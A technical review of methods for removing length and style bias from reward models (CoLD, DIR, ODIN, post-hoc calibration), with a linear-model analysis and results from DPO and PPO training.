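The estimator also gets an explicit target, step length. Training fits the product r · σ(b) to labels that mark each step as correct or incorrect, where r is the process reward model's score for the step and b is the estimator's output. One added term penalizes the squared correlation between r and the step's length, and another rewards the squared correlation between b and length.

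CoLD keeps the estimator after training, unlike the other joint methods. The final score for a step of ℓ tokens is

$$r^* = \sigma(b)\,(r - c) - \alpha\,\ell$$

The constant c sets the strength of the correction, and αℓ is an ordinary length penalty. Zheng and colleagues justify the subtraction as removing a counterfactual score, the one a step of this length would get if its correctness had no influence. Nobody can observe that score, so they use the estimator's output and the penalty together in its place.

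The formula penalizes long steps unevenly. Suppose σ(b) is 0.6 for a long step and 0.4 for a short one, and c is 1.1, a value that worked well in most of the experiments. If both steps have r = 0.9, the long one ends up 0.04 lower. If both have r = 0.3, it ends up 0.16 lower, so the length penalty is four times as large for a doubtful step as for a good one. With c = 0.7, which gave the best accuracy for one set of solutions, the long step with r = 0.9 would end up 0.04 higher than the short one. The squared correlation doesn't determine whether b rises or falls with length. If b fell with length, all these effects would be reversed.

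The published training loss also needs a correction. It applies a logistic function to r · σ(b), which already lies between 0 and 1, so the predicted probability that a step is correct can't fall below 50%, even for steps labeled as wrong.

### CoLD against post-hoc correction on the same solutions

Zheng and colleagues provide a rare comparison of joint training with both the product of experts and post-hoc calibration on fixed data. They collected 16 solutions for each question in two mathematics benchmarks, MATH500 and GSM-Plus. Eight came directly from a language model, and the other eight were longer versions of these, made by repeating or rewording each step. A manual check of 300 rewritten sentences found that 95.3% kept their meaning. The reward model then selected one solution per question, scoring each by its weakest step. The table shows how often the selected solution was correct,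 averaged over the two benchmarks, for each of the three language models that generated solutions.

| Correction | Llama-3-70B | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MuggleMath-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9% | 48.2% | 44.8% |
| Fixed length penalty | 58.2% | 48.4% | 44.7% |
| Product of experts | 59.2% | 46.3% | 43.9% |
| Local mean | 55.4% | 44.8% | 41.4% |
| LOWESS | 54.3% | 41.2% | 37.1% |
| CoLD, estimator trained separately | 60.1% | 49.2% | 45.5% |
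| CoLD, joint training | 61.5% | 49.3% | 45.9% |

The published average for LOWESS with Llama is 47.2%, but its results on the two benchmarks (39.0% and 69.6%) average 54.3%.

LOWESS did worst in every column, 4 to 8 points below no correction. Zheng and colleagues say only that methods designed for ordinary reward models don't carry over well to process reward models. A more specific cause may be the pooled curve, which also made reward models favor longer answers in Fein and colleagues' tests on grade-school mathematics. Here too, LOWESS raised the average length of the selected Llama solutions on MATH500, from 556 to 591 tokens. This is strong evidence against applying a pooled curve to mathematics, but a curve fitted within each question might do much better.

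Comparing the two versions of CoLD is a cleaner test of joint training. In the separate version, the process reward model stays frozen and only the estimator learns, so it is a post-hoc correction with the same final formula as the joint version. Joint training added 1.4 points for Llama's solutions but 0.1 and 0.4 points for the others. It took about five hours on four A100 data-center processors, while training the estimator alone took three hours on one consumer graphics card.

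The simple length penalty accounts for much of CoLD's effect on length. With Llama's solutions, joint training without the penalty reduced the average length from 440 to 366 tokens, and adding the penalty reduced it to 258. With MetaMath's solutions, the average fell from 445 to 421 without the penalty and to 308 with it. Half of the candidates were deliberately padded, so a reward model could select shorter solutions without getting better at judging correctness.

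Removing the noise from the estimator's input lowered accuracy on Llama's solutions from 49.2% to 47.2% on MATH500 and from 73.8% to 71.4% on GSM-Plus, presumably because the estimator then learned some of the reasoning as well as the length. Larger amounts of noise made little difference. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution, CoLD had an average F1 score of 60.9, while a comparable 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same human-labeled steps scored 56.5.

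### Removing information about the bias from the reward model

Li and colleagues use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero only when the two are independent, so it detects relations that a linear correlation misses. Their method, DIR, tries to keep the reward model's predictions informative about the labels but uninformative about the bias feature.

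Exact mutual information is too hard to compute, so DIR estimates it with a small classifier. For each pair, the classifier takes the difference between the reward model's last hidden states for the chosen and rejected responses and predicts a simple label, such as whether the chosen response is longer. The reward model computes its score from those same hidden states, so if the classifier can't do better than chance, the score probably carries little information about which response is longer either.

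The classifier and the reward model train in alternation. The classifier learns to predict the label, and the reward model learns to fit the human preferences while making the label harder to predict. For pair i in a batch of B pairs, the reward model's penalty is

$$\log q(b_i \mid \Delta h_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} \log q(b_j \mid \Delta h_i)$$

Here Δh is the difference in hidden states, b is the bias label, and q is the probability that the classifier gives to a label. The penalty compares the probability the classifier gives to the pair's true label with the probabilities it gives to the labels of the whole batch. When half of the pairs have each label, the penalty is about 1.1 if the classifier gives the true label a probability of 90%, and zero if it gives 50%. In the published equations, this term has the opposite sign, which would make the label easier to predict. A weight λ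 sets how much the penalty counts relative to the ranking loss. After training, the developer discards the classifier.

A yes-or-no label compares two responses to the same prompt, so the reward model can't satisfy the penalty by shifting all the rewards for a prompt, as it can in *ODIN*. But a difference of five tokens counts as much as one of five hundred. The penalty also misses any length information that the classifier fails to find.

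On RM-Bench, the linear correlation between length and reward fell modestly, from 0.533 with ordinary training to 0.468 with joint training. The results depend heavily on λ. With λ = 1, the recommended setting, accuracy was 88.9% on the Easy split, where style favors the correct response, and 47.9% on Hard. With λ = 10, accuracy was 74.9% on Easy and 64.4% on Hard, so the gap shrank from 41 points to 10. The average over RM-Bench's four subject areas rose slightly, from 69.4% to 70.2%.

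Li and colleagues describe λ = 10 as overcorrection because accuracy on RewardBench fell sharply. RM-Bench supports a different reading, since style should not affect which response is correct there, and accuracy was still higher on Easy than on Hard even at λ = 10. Most of the length bias evidently remains at the recommended setting. A developer choosing λ has to decide which benchmark better resembles the responses the reward model will score.

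### Extending the method to agreement and formatting

DIR can target any bias that a developer can label. Li and colleagues tested it on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, by adding the phrase "Yes, you are right." to some responses in a preference dataset. In one version, they added it in 80% of the pairs, and the chosen response received it 70% of the time. Ordinary training then gave 86.4% accuracy on unaltered test pairs but 79.7% when the rejected response began with the phrase. DIR raised these figures to 87.2% and 86.2%. Real flattery takes many forms, though, so it may be harder for a classifier to recognize than a fixed phrase.

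For formatting, they added pairs of otherwise identical responses in which the label favored bold text or a list. Pairs favoring bold text made up only 0.7% of the training data and pairs favoring lists 1.4%, yet the ordinary reward model scored bold text higher 89.0% of the time and lists higher 92.5% of the time. DIR reduced these rates to 51.2% and 52.0%. Accuracy rose by 6 to 9 points on three parts of a filtered version of RewardBench and fell from 98.3% to 93.0% on the fourth.

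To remove several biases at once, DIR uses a separate classifier and penalty for each. The penalties can interfere with one another, as the table shows for length and sycophancy. The column headings give the share of training pairs that contained the added phrase, and accuracy is measured on test pairs whose rejected response contained it.

| Training | Length correlation, 40% | Accuracy, 40% | Length correlation, 80% | Accuracy, 80% |
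|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.481 | 82.6% | 0.467 | 79.7% |
| Length penalty term only | 0.424 | – | 0.408 | – |
| Sycophancy penalty term only | – | 88.6% | – | 86.2% |
| Both | 0.445 | 84.4% | 0.424 | 85.1% |

Using both terms improved on ordinary training in every column, but each bias shrank less than when DIR targeted it alone. With 40% of the pairs altered, adding the length term erased about two-thirds of the gain against sycophancy. The combination still had the highest average accuracy on RM-Bench, at 70.0%, compared with 67.3% for ordinary training and 68.4% for the length term alone.

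### What each design can remove

The designs can remove different biases because their losses measure different things.

| Method | What the loss discourages | Relations it can detect | Biases tested | Kept after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ODIN* | Correlation between quality score and length | Linear | Length | Quality head |
| FiMi-RM | Correlation between reward and a fitted length curve | Linear and curved | Length | Reward model |
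| CoLD | Correlation between step score and length | Linear, plus patterns the estimator learns | Length | Reward model, estimator and length penalty |
| DIR | Information about a bias label in the hidden states | Any that the classifier can find | Length, sycophancy, formatting | Reward model |

A more flexible loss doesn't guarantee a larger correction. DIR can in principle detect every relation that FiMi-RM can, but at its recommended setting it left a large length bias on RM-Bench. FiMi-RM nearly equalized accuracy in one of its two models. The experiments used different data and reward models, and neither compared the two methods, so we can't tell from them which works better.

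All four methods require the developer to identify and measure the bias beforehand. Google DeepMind makes this objection to *ODIN* in slides on a competing method, which changes the training data instead of adding a bias component. *ODIN* handles a single observed artifact, while the data-based method is meant to remove artifacts that nobody has measured. A regression on length has the same limit as *ODIN*, because it can't subtract a feature missing from its data.

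## When the two approaches produce the same reward

In a simple linear model, subtracting a fitted length effect after training gives the same reward as jointly training a second component to absorb that effect, but this reward is not quite the one a developer would want.

### Subtraction in a linear model

Take the responses to one prompt, and measure each response's quality q and length L in standard deviations from the average. The correlation between them is ρ. Annotators value quality but also give a bonus of a for each standard deviation of length, and a reward model has learned their preferences exactly:

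$$r = q + aL$$

A regression of reward on length alone has the slope

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r, L)}{\mathrm{Var}(L)} = a + \rho$$

The a is the annotators' bonus. The ρ appears because longer answers are better on average, and the regression has no way to tell the two apart. Subtracting the fitted effect leaves

$$r - (a + \rho)L = q - \rho L$$

The correction replaces the length bonus with a penalty. With a = 0.5 and ρ = 0.4, the slope is 0.9. If two answers are equally good and one is a standard deviation longer, the longer one scores 0.5 higher before the correction and 0.4 lower after it. The penalty vanishes only if ρ is zero, which Huang and colleagues assume by treating average quality as the same at any two lengths.

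Here ρL is the average quality of answers of length L, so the corrected reward, q − ρL, measures how good an answer is for its length. It can be a worse guide to quality than the biased reward, as the table shows for a = 0.5.

| ρ | Slope removed | Uncorrected reward's correlation with quality | Corrected reward's correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
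| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

The break-even point is ρ = 0.37. If annotators give a larger bonus, there is more bias to remove, so the break-even point rises, reaching 0.5 at a = 1. Simulations show the same pattern. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, gave a simulated judge a bonus of 1 and found that correction began to hurt at a correlation of about 0.45. In other settings, that point ranged from 0.22 to 0.60. Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, used a bonus of 1.2 and measured how often a good item outscored a bad one. Subtraction raised that rate from 0.783 to 0.951 when quality and the surface feature were uncorrelated, but lowered it from 0.933 to 0.737 when their correlation was 0.8.

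### Joint training with a constraint

Now train two experts together on the same preferences. The main expert can use both quality and length, while the bias-only expert sees only length. The Bradley-Terry loss makes their sum match q + aL. If the bias-only expert learns a slope of b, the main expert must supply the rest:

$$m = q + (a - b)L$$

Suppose the developer also requires the main expert's output to be uncorrelated with length, as the correlation loss in *ODIN* does. The covariance of m with L is ρ + a − b, so b must equal a + ρ. The main expert is then q − ρL, which is also what subtraction gives. The constraint doesn't hurt the fit, because the bias-only expert can account for any length effect removed from the main expert.

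Two-stage training gives the same result if both stages minimize squared error. The developer first fits the bias-only expert without any information about quality, so it learns the full slope, a + ρ. The developer then freezes it, and the main expert can only learn the remainder, q − ρL. Statisticians call this partialling out, and Lamparth and colleagues connect the subtraction to the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, a classical result about fitting a regression in stages.

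Xu and colleagues observed this agreement in an experiment with real AI judges. They built sets of 30 answers from true and false statements, each with exactly five fully correct answers, and padded some answers with clauses that sounded authoritative but added nothing. Five inexpensive judges favored the padded answers, and a ranking based on their raw verdicts recovered 61% of the correct answers on average. A model that estimated quality and bias together recovered 85%, as did a simple regression that removed the length effect afterward. Padding was unrelated to quality in these sets, so ρ was about zero and both methods could recover the true ranking.

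### Joint training without a constraint

If training uses only the preference loss, the main expert can end up as q + kL for any value of k. The bias-only expert learns the remaining (a − k)L, so the predictions are the same for every k. The value of k depends on details of the training.

In the earlier example, the bias-only expert learned three times as fast as the main expert, which kept a quarter of the length effect. The same split here gives the main expert a reward of q + 0.125L, if its inputs are quality and length and training minimizes squared error. If the main expert instead starts from a pretrained network that already gives length a weight of 0.4, its reward ends at q + 0.425L.

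The way the network encodes its inputs also affects the reward. Suppose the main expert receives quality and, in place of length, the part of length that quality doesn't predict, again scaled to a standard deviation of one. It has the same information as before and can express the same rewards, but when trained from zero with the same learning rates, it ends at q − 0.175L. This reward penalizes long answers, while the one from the original encoding favors them, even though both fit the data equally well.

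Capacity matters too. A bias-only expert that reads the whole response can take some of q as well, as Shen and colleagues' probably did.

Xu and colleagues prove that when each answer has its own quality q and a fixed length L, pairwise comparisons determine only the sum q + aL, not its two parts, however much data is collected. They checked this on 48 sets of real judge verdicts by changing the length coefficient a and refitting everything else. The fit didn't change, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Their model can separate the two parts only because they assume in advance that quality and length are unrelated. Under that assumption, everything that varies with length counts as bias, so their model also subtracts a + ρ, apart from some shrinkage toward zero.

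### Where the linear result is only approximate

Preference models use a logistic loss, not squared error. When a logistic regression omits something that affects the outcome, its slopes shrink toward zero because the omitted factor makes the outcomes look noisier. In the running example, suppose the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and the two responses in each pair are drawn independently. A bias-only expert trained on length then learns a slope of about 0.7 instead of 0.9, and the main expert, trained second, ends near q − 0.2L. Two-stage training penalizes length about half as much as a least-squares correction of the finished scores does. A direct constraint on correlation avoids this difference because it works on the scores.

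Zero linear correlation also doesn't rule out a curved effect of length. Suppose annotators also give a bonus of 0.2L², favoring both very short and very long answers. If lengths are spread symmetrically around the average, L² is uncorrelated with L, and neither a straight-line subtraction nor *ODIN*'s constraint removes the bonus. An answer two standard deviations from the average length in either direction keeps a bonus of 0.8. Fitting a curve, as LOWESS and FiMi-RM do, would capture this effect.

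Removing the linear part of an effect can even make the rest of it easier to detect. Weon and Kang trained a nonlinear model to use a classifier's scores on SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, to recover a prediction based on surface features. The model's success rose from 0.581 before they corrected the scores to 0.827 afterward, where 0.5 is chance.

### Controlling for more than length

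The slope a + ρ is a marginal effect, the total change in reward associated with length. If the regression also included a perfect measure of quality, the slope on length would be the partial effect, a, and subtracting aL would leave q. Real regressions can control for quality only partly. Length-controlled AlpacaEval, for instance, controls for the model and the instruction. If such controls reduced the link between quality and length from 0.4 to 0.1, the slope would be 0.6 and the corrected reward would be q − 0.1L. Joint training constrained only on length would still give q − 0.4L.

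Controlling for length doesn't show whether the length effect is bias or a real difference in quality. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) removed a direction linked to empathy from a language model's activations and had GPT-4o rate the responses. Among responses to the same prompt, GPT-4o gave 0.0067 points more for each extra word. Removing the direction lowered cognitive-empathy scores by 0.40 points, but holding length fixed reduced the drop to 0.13, which was no longer statistically significant. However, removing the direction had also shortened the responses, so the adjustment may also have removed a real loss of empathy that came from writing less.

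The choice of features can matter as much as the controls. Weon and Kang tested a reward model on programs they had run to check for correctness. The model penalized a bare comment line but rewarded a longer docstring (a description at the start of a function). Correcting for length alone raised the docstring bonus on correct programs from 0.08 to 0.62. Correcting for several formatting features together brought all the effects close to zero.

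### Fitting on different data

The two approaches also produce different rewards when a developer fits them on different data. Suppose ρ is 0.4 in the preference data but 0.1 in the audit distribution used for post-hoc adjustment. Joint training then gives q − 0.4L, and post-hoc adjustment gives q − 0.1L. Each reward is uncorrelated with length on the data used to fit it, but on the other dataset, the jointly trained reward has a correlation of about −0.3 with length and the adjusted reward has one of about +0.3.

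Pooling prompts, which distorted the LOWESS curve on mathematics questions, causes a similar mismatch. Lamparth and colleagues show that a pooled slope mixes the slope within prompts with the slope across the prompts' averages. If these slopes are 0.9 and −0.3, and half of the variation in length lies between prompts, the pooled slope is 0.3. Subtracting 0.3L from the reward leaves q + 0.2L within each prompt, which still favors longer responses.

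*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) avoids the pooling problem by normalizing rewards and lengths for each prompt before fitting a line. It fits a separate line to each trained model's outputs, which guarantees zero linear correlation between length and corrected reward for every model. But two models can then receive different corrections to the same reward, so their corrected scores aren't on the same scale.

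### Learning new features

In the linear model, the reward model's features stay fixed, but real joint training can change them.

The design in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) depends entirely on this freedom. It splits the network's representation of a response into a causal part, which alone determines the reward, and a non-causal part. An extra output predicts the preference from the non-causal part, and training pushes the network to make that prediction fail. Another loss requires the two parts together to preserve the original representation. The developer does not have to name length as a bias.

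In the linear model, this design would leave the bias in place. Length predicts the annotators' choices, so training would push it out of the non-causal part, and the causal part would have to learn q + aL to fit the labels. Yang and colleagues still report rewards that are less sensitive to length, possibly because the causal part is also limited in how much information it can carry. That limit could remove the kind of dependence on length that Singhal and colleagues found in ordinary reward models, which the labels don't support. It wouldn't remove a preference for length that annotators really have.

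### Whether length should be removed at all

Both corrections treat everything that varies with length as bias. Hu, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that much of it is quality. They split a judge's preference into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers things like correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. In the linear model, ρ is then positive because longer answers usually contain more information.

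In one experiment to separate the effect of information from that of length, GPT-4's answers were pasted three times over, which made them much longer without adding anything new. The repeated answers won less than half of their comparisons with the originals. Answers written to be detailed won more often than the originals, and concise ones won less often. However, the distinction between information and length depends partly on how information is defined. The measure used here is a form of entropy, which doesn't show whether a reader needs the information.

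Their human study is more persuasive. People and a GPT-4 judge compared three kinds of GPT-4 answers, first with AlpacaEval's usual baseline answers and then with reference answers of similar length. The third kind of GPT-4 answer came from a prompt asking for relevant, logical and detailed answers. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Answers | Humans, usual baseline | Judge, usual baseline | Judge, length-controlled | Humans, similar length | Judge, similar length |
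|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Relevant, logical and detailed | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

Against the usual baseline, the judge's raw win rates differ from the human ones by about 4 points on average, and the length-controlled rates differ by about 16. Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length after the fact is unreliable. But the length-controlled rate estimates the win rate at equal length, so it is fairer to compare it with the human results for answers of similar length. The average gap there is about 6 points. Most of the 16-point gap therefore comes from comparing length-controlled rates with human rates that don't control for length, although the 9.5-point gap for the last row is still large.

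Other tests confirm that correcting a reward for length can also remove information about quality. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human ratings, Xu and colleagues' correction reduced the share of top summaries that were recovered from 52% to 43%, because people rated longer summaries higher. Zheng and colleagues found that a length penalty alone made the selected mathematical solutions shorter but no more accurate. They suspect that it removed useful reasoning steps along with redundant ones.

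Regression adjustment can make even an unbiased judge less accurate. In the linear model, a judge with a = 0 still gets a slope of ρ, and subtracting it leaves q − ρL. Weon and Kang showed this with three AI judges that had no detectable preference for commented code. They selected programs so that correctness and comments increasingly coincided. When the correct programs were exactly the commented ones, subtracting the fitted comment effect reduced how often the judges preferred the correct program by 27 to 33 percentage points.

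### What preference data can identify

Ordinary preference data can't show how much of the length effect is legitimate. Lamparth and colleagues describe length as having a direct effect on quality, through completeness, and indirect links through habits such as hedging and flattery. Many combinations of the two would produce the same choices.

Comparing annotators can help in principle. Ng and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model can recover the factors that all annotators care about, even if nobody has measured the bias. The proof requires each annotator's reward to be linear in the underlying factors and no spurious factor to influence every annotator. This approach is poorly suited to length bias because a preference for longer answers is so common. If every annotator shares that preference, the method can't distinguish it from a genuine value.

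A more direct solution is to vary length while keeping the content the same. Xu and colleagues wrote each answer in a terse and a verbose version and assumed that both had the same quality. Quality then cancels out when a judge compares the two versions, so the choice reveals *a* directly. The same judges whose verdicts had carried no information about the split now gave a clear estimate, which became more precise with more answers. Weon and Kang similarly added comments to both correct and incorrect programs, which made ρ zero by design. Subtraction then reduced the effect of comments by about 0.12 and changed the gap between correct and incorrect programs by less than 0.01.

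Such experiments measure how the judge responds to one kind of extra text. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini always preferred the more elaborate of two answers with equal content but penalized obvious filler. Weon and Kang's correction also did not work reliably on three other styles of comment, and it increased the effect of one of them.

A developer who can't run an experiment like this can use a few trusted labels to decide whether to apply a correction. Xu and colleagues apply it only if the corrected ranking agrees with those labels at least as well as the raw ranking does. With ten or more labels, their rule never applied the correction where length was a legitimate sign of quality. But even with 40 labels, it applied the correction in only 59% of the trials where length was a spurious signal.

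### Comparing answers at equal length anyway

A user may want to compare answers at equal length even if longer ones really are better. Someone reading on a phone has limited space, and a company may pay for every token. If a model wins by writing twice as much, that doesn't show it would give the better answer within the user's limit. The length-controlled rate and Hu and colleagues' matched references both address whether it would, without assuming that length is worthless.

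This is a good reason to control for length in a ranking, but a weaker reason to subtract it from a reward. When two answers have the same length, q + aL and q − ρL rank them identically, so the correction matters only when the lengths differ. It then lowers the longer answer's reward by ρ for each standard deviation of extra length, and ρ depends on how quality and length happened to vary together in the data. A developer who wants shorter answers to save readers time should instead base the penalty on how valuable that time is.

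## What policies do when trained on the corrected rewards

A correction that works on a fixed set of responses may fail once a policy learns to maximize the corrected reward. Researchers have trained or selected policies on corrected rewards with DPO, best-of-N and reinforcement learning, but rarely on both kinds of correction at once.

### Why a correction can stop working during training

For the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective, a short formula links reward to length. Let k = 1/β, so that a larger k means harder optimization. As k grows, the average length L of the policy's answers to a prompt changes at the rate

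$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[L]}{dk} = \mathrm{Cov}_\pi(r, L)$$

The covariance is taken over the current policy's answers to that prompt. If a correction makes this covariance zero for the starting model, average length doesn't change at first. Later changes in length depend on the covariance among the new answers.

Training favors answers with a high corrected reward, meaning those that score unusually well for their length. Suppose the reward model overvalues a closing summary by 0.5 points, and one in ten of the starting model's 300-word answers has one. Summaries raise the fitted curve by only 0.05 points at that length. If the trained policy ends every 300-word answer with a summary, those answers score 0.45 points above the old curve. If its short answers have no summary, the corrected reward favors length again.

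The fitted relation between reward and length can also change simply because the responses have different lengths. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a reward with a curved length effect and subtracted a straight line fitted to audit responses. They compared two sets of audit responses, using the same reward model and starting policy. When the audit responses had average length, the fitted slope was 1.0, and the correction lowered the true quality of the optimized policy. When they were 1.5 standard deviations shorter, the slope was −1.4, and the correction raised quality.

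They also cite evidence of such a shift in real training. Park and colleagues (2024) examined the implicit reward of DPO policies, which measures how much more likely training has made each answer. This reward was only weakly correlated with length on the preference data but substantially correlated with it on answers sampled from the trained policy. Even with a length penalty in the DPO loss, length explained 19% to 37% of its variation on sampled answers in 11 of 12 settings.

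A developer can update a fitted curve by sampling new answers, scoring them with the same reward model and fitting again. This requires no new preference labels, and the fitting itself takes seconds. But the corrected reward then changes during training, so scores from different stages aren't comparable.

Updating a jointly trained main expert means retraining it. The ranking loss requires preference labels, which don't exist for the new answers. A developer could compute the correlation penalties in *ODIN* and FiMi-RM on unlabeled answers, because they require only rewards and lengths, but would still have to change the reward model's weights.

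### Why other biases can grow

A length correction can make other biases worse even if it stays accurate. The formula above holds for any feature of an answer, so a policy's tone becomes more confident, for example, if its more confident answers tend to get higher rewards.

Lamparth and colleagues analyze this with normally distributed features, which keeps the covariances fixed during training. Suppose the reward is the sum of length, confident tone and quality, each measured in standard deviations. Longer answers tend to be less confident (correlation −0.5) and somewhat better (0.3), while confidence and quality are uncorrelated. With β = 1, training shifts the policy's averages by the amounts in the table. The corrected reward subtracts 0.8 per standard deviation of length, which makes it uncorrelated with length.

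| Feature | Change with original reward | Change with corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +0.8 | 0 |
| Confident tone | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| Quality | +1.3 | +1.06 |

The original reward for length had indirectly limited confident tone, because long answers hedge more. Removing that reward nearly doubles the increase in confident tone and loses some of the gain in quality. A jointly trained main expert with the same corrected reward would produce the same policy, so neither approach prevents one bias from replacing another in this way.

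### Fitted curves under DPO

Huang et al. and Shinoda et al. both tested LOWESS calibration with DPO. They used the same responses, sampled from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it before training. For each prompt, they formed a preference pair from the highest- and lowest-scoring of five responses. The table compares DPO on the original and calibrated rewards. Both win rates are percentages from AlpacaEval, and lengths are in characters. The two teams used different versions of GRM, with 8 billion and 2 billion parameters.

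| Study | Policy and reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Length before DPO | Length, original reward | Length, calibrated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | Llama, FsfairX | 41.82 → 51.37 | – | 1,967 | 2,404 | 1,867 |
| Huang | Llama, GRM 8B | 41.00 → 50.49 | – | 1,967 | 2,438 | 1,858 |
| Huang | Gemma, FsfairX | 62.79 → 69.54 | – | 1,521 | 2,365 | 1,798 |
| Huang | Gemma, GRM 8B | 63.21 → 70.45 | – | 1,521 | 2,106 | 1,780 |
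| Shinoda | Llama, FsfairX | 37.78 → 43.11 | 49.74 → 47.07 | 1,968 | 2,368 | 1,929 |
| Shinoda | Llama, GRM 2B | 37.53 → 39.77 | 47.47 → 47.59 | 1,968 | 2,193 | 2,119 |
| Shinoda | Gemma, FsfairX | 55.32 → 60.60 | 58.56 → 51.32 | 1,507 | 1,931 | 1,522 |
| Shinoda | Gemma, GRM 2B | 58.77 → 59.92 | 57.24 → 55.55 | 1,507 | 1,779 | 1,659 |

Answer length changed roughly as the covariance formula predicts. DPO on the original rewards made answers 11% to 55% longer than before training, while DPO on the calibrated rewards left them between 6% shorter and 18% longer.

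The length-controlled win rate rose in all eight experiments. Huang and colleagues found gains of about 9.5 points for Llama and 7 for Gemma. With the same policies and FsfairX, Shinoda and colleagues found gains of about 5.3 points. Different training settings may explain part of the gap. The gains were smallest with the 2-billion-parameter GRM, which had little length bias to begin with.

Huang and colleagues also varied the strength of the correction by multiplying the curve by a constant between 0 and 1 before subtracting it. As the constant rose, Llama's answers became steadily shorter and its win rate mostly increased. Gemma's results were less regular. With GRM, a constant of 0.2 raised the win rate by 4 points without shortening the answers. With FsfairX and a constant of 0.4, answers were longer than with no correction. Differences of a few points between single runs therefore call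 for some caution.

These experiments don't test whether a fitted curve becomes outdated as the policy changes. The starting model generated the responses, and the developers chose all the preference pairs before training began, so the reward model never scored a response from the changed policy. The developers applied the curve only to the responses they had used to fit it.

### Grading a length correction with a length-controlled score

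These win rates are somewhat circular because calibration removes the average effect of length from the training reward, and the length-controlled win rate removes a fitted effect of length from the judge's verdicts. If a policy drops useful material that makes its responses longer, both corrections may understate the loss.

The raw win rates are less favorable. For Gemma with FsfairX, the raw rate fell by 7.2 points while the length-controlled rate rose by 5.3. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that calibration penalized long answers more than necessary. But the raw rate isn't neutral either, because the GPT-4 judge tends to favor longer answers.

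The controlled win rate can be misleading on its own. The fixed length penalty beat calibration on this measure in all four of Shinoda and colleagues' settings. But for Llama with GRM, the penalty raised the controlled win rate from 37.53 to 44.49 while lowering the raw one from 47.47 to 40.18. The score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o rates answers on a scale of 1 to 10, also fell from 7.45 to 7.29, slightly below the model's score before DPO. The answers were 20% shorter than before training, so the penalty did more than cancel a preference for length.

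However, shorter answers don't automatically raise the controlled win rate. When Dubois and colleagues asked models to be concise, the models' controlled win rates usually fell. Lamparth and colleagues cite another test in which one model's controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending only on how long it was told to make its answers. That difference is as large as several of the gains from calibration.

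Tests with definite right answers avoid the circularity, and Huang and colleagues tested their policies on eight such benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Ordinary DPO with FsfairX lowered Gemma's average from 63.69 to 55.28, and both calibration and the fixed penalty made the drop smaller. This supports the correction, although an average can hide a loss on one of the tasks.

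Calibration did less well on MT-Bench, where it lowered the score by 0.11 to 0.20 points in three of Shinoda and colleagues' four settings. These small losses are hard to interpret because GPT-4o may itself give longer answers higher scores.

Their own method, which suppresses bias-related neurons in the reward model, raised the controlled win rate in all four settings, by 0.4 to 4.4 points, and the raw win rate in three. The answers hardly changed in length, so the controlled win rate can improve at least somewhat without shorter answers.

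Shinoda and colleagues also looked for changes in other style features. With FsfairX, calibration reduced Gemma's bold text and paragraph breaks by about as much as it reduced answer length, so there was no sign of a shift toward formatting. With GRM, exclamation marks rose from 0.50 to 0.62 per answer. This could be bias substitution, but the increase is only about one exclamation mark per eight answers, and the number fell slightly with FsfairX.

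### Product of experts under PPO

The main policy test of the original joint method uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. Unlike in the DPO experiments, the correction has to work on new answers that the policy generates throughout training.

Shen and colleagues trained policies on prompts from the HH-RLHF and rm-static datasets. The table shows the results for Alpaca. The score comes from a reward model built on GPT-J, while the reward models they trained were built on other language models. Lengths appear to be in characters, since answers were limited to 512 tokens.

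| Reward used in PPO | Length, HH-RLHF | GPT-J score, HH-RLHF | Length, rm-static | GPT-J score, rm-static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | 513 | 0.191 | 532 | 0.193 |
| Ordinary reward model | 689 | 0.241 | 721 | 0.291 |
| Main expert | 586 | 0.221 | 617 | 0.289 |
| Bias-only expert | 684 | 0.148 | 713 | 0.152 |

Using the main expert instead of an ordinary reward model reduced the average answer length on HH-RLHF from 689 to 586. This change removed a little over half of the growth in length on both collections. The results were similar for LLaMA and BLOOMZ, although their answers had grown much less. Shen and colleagues report that length kept increasing throughout training with the ordinary reward model but leveled off with the main expert.

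The results for the bias-only expert are the best evidence that the two experts learned different things. A policy trained on its rewards wrote answers almost as long as those from ordinary PPO, but scored lower on the GPT-J model than the untrained policy did. The main expert kept more of what the GPT-J model rewards, even though the two experts were almost equally accurate on preference pairs.

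The results from Shen and colleagues don't consistently support their claim that their method raises reward scores while shortening answers. For LLaMA, all five of their test reward models scored the main expert's policy lower than the ordinary PPO policy on both collections. Some of those reward models have a length bias, so a small drop in score could be consistent with equal or better quality.

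Human judgments are more useful here. People preferred the main expert's Alpaca policy to ordinary PPO 57.47% of the time, counting ties as half a win, and GPT-4 preferred it 59.56% of the time. Shen and colleagues used only a limited number of examples for the human comparison and don't report its uncertainty.

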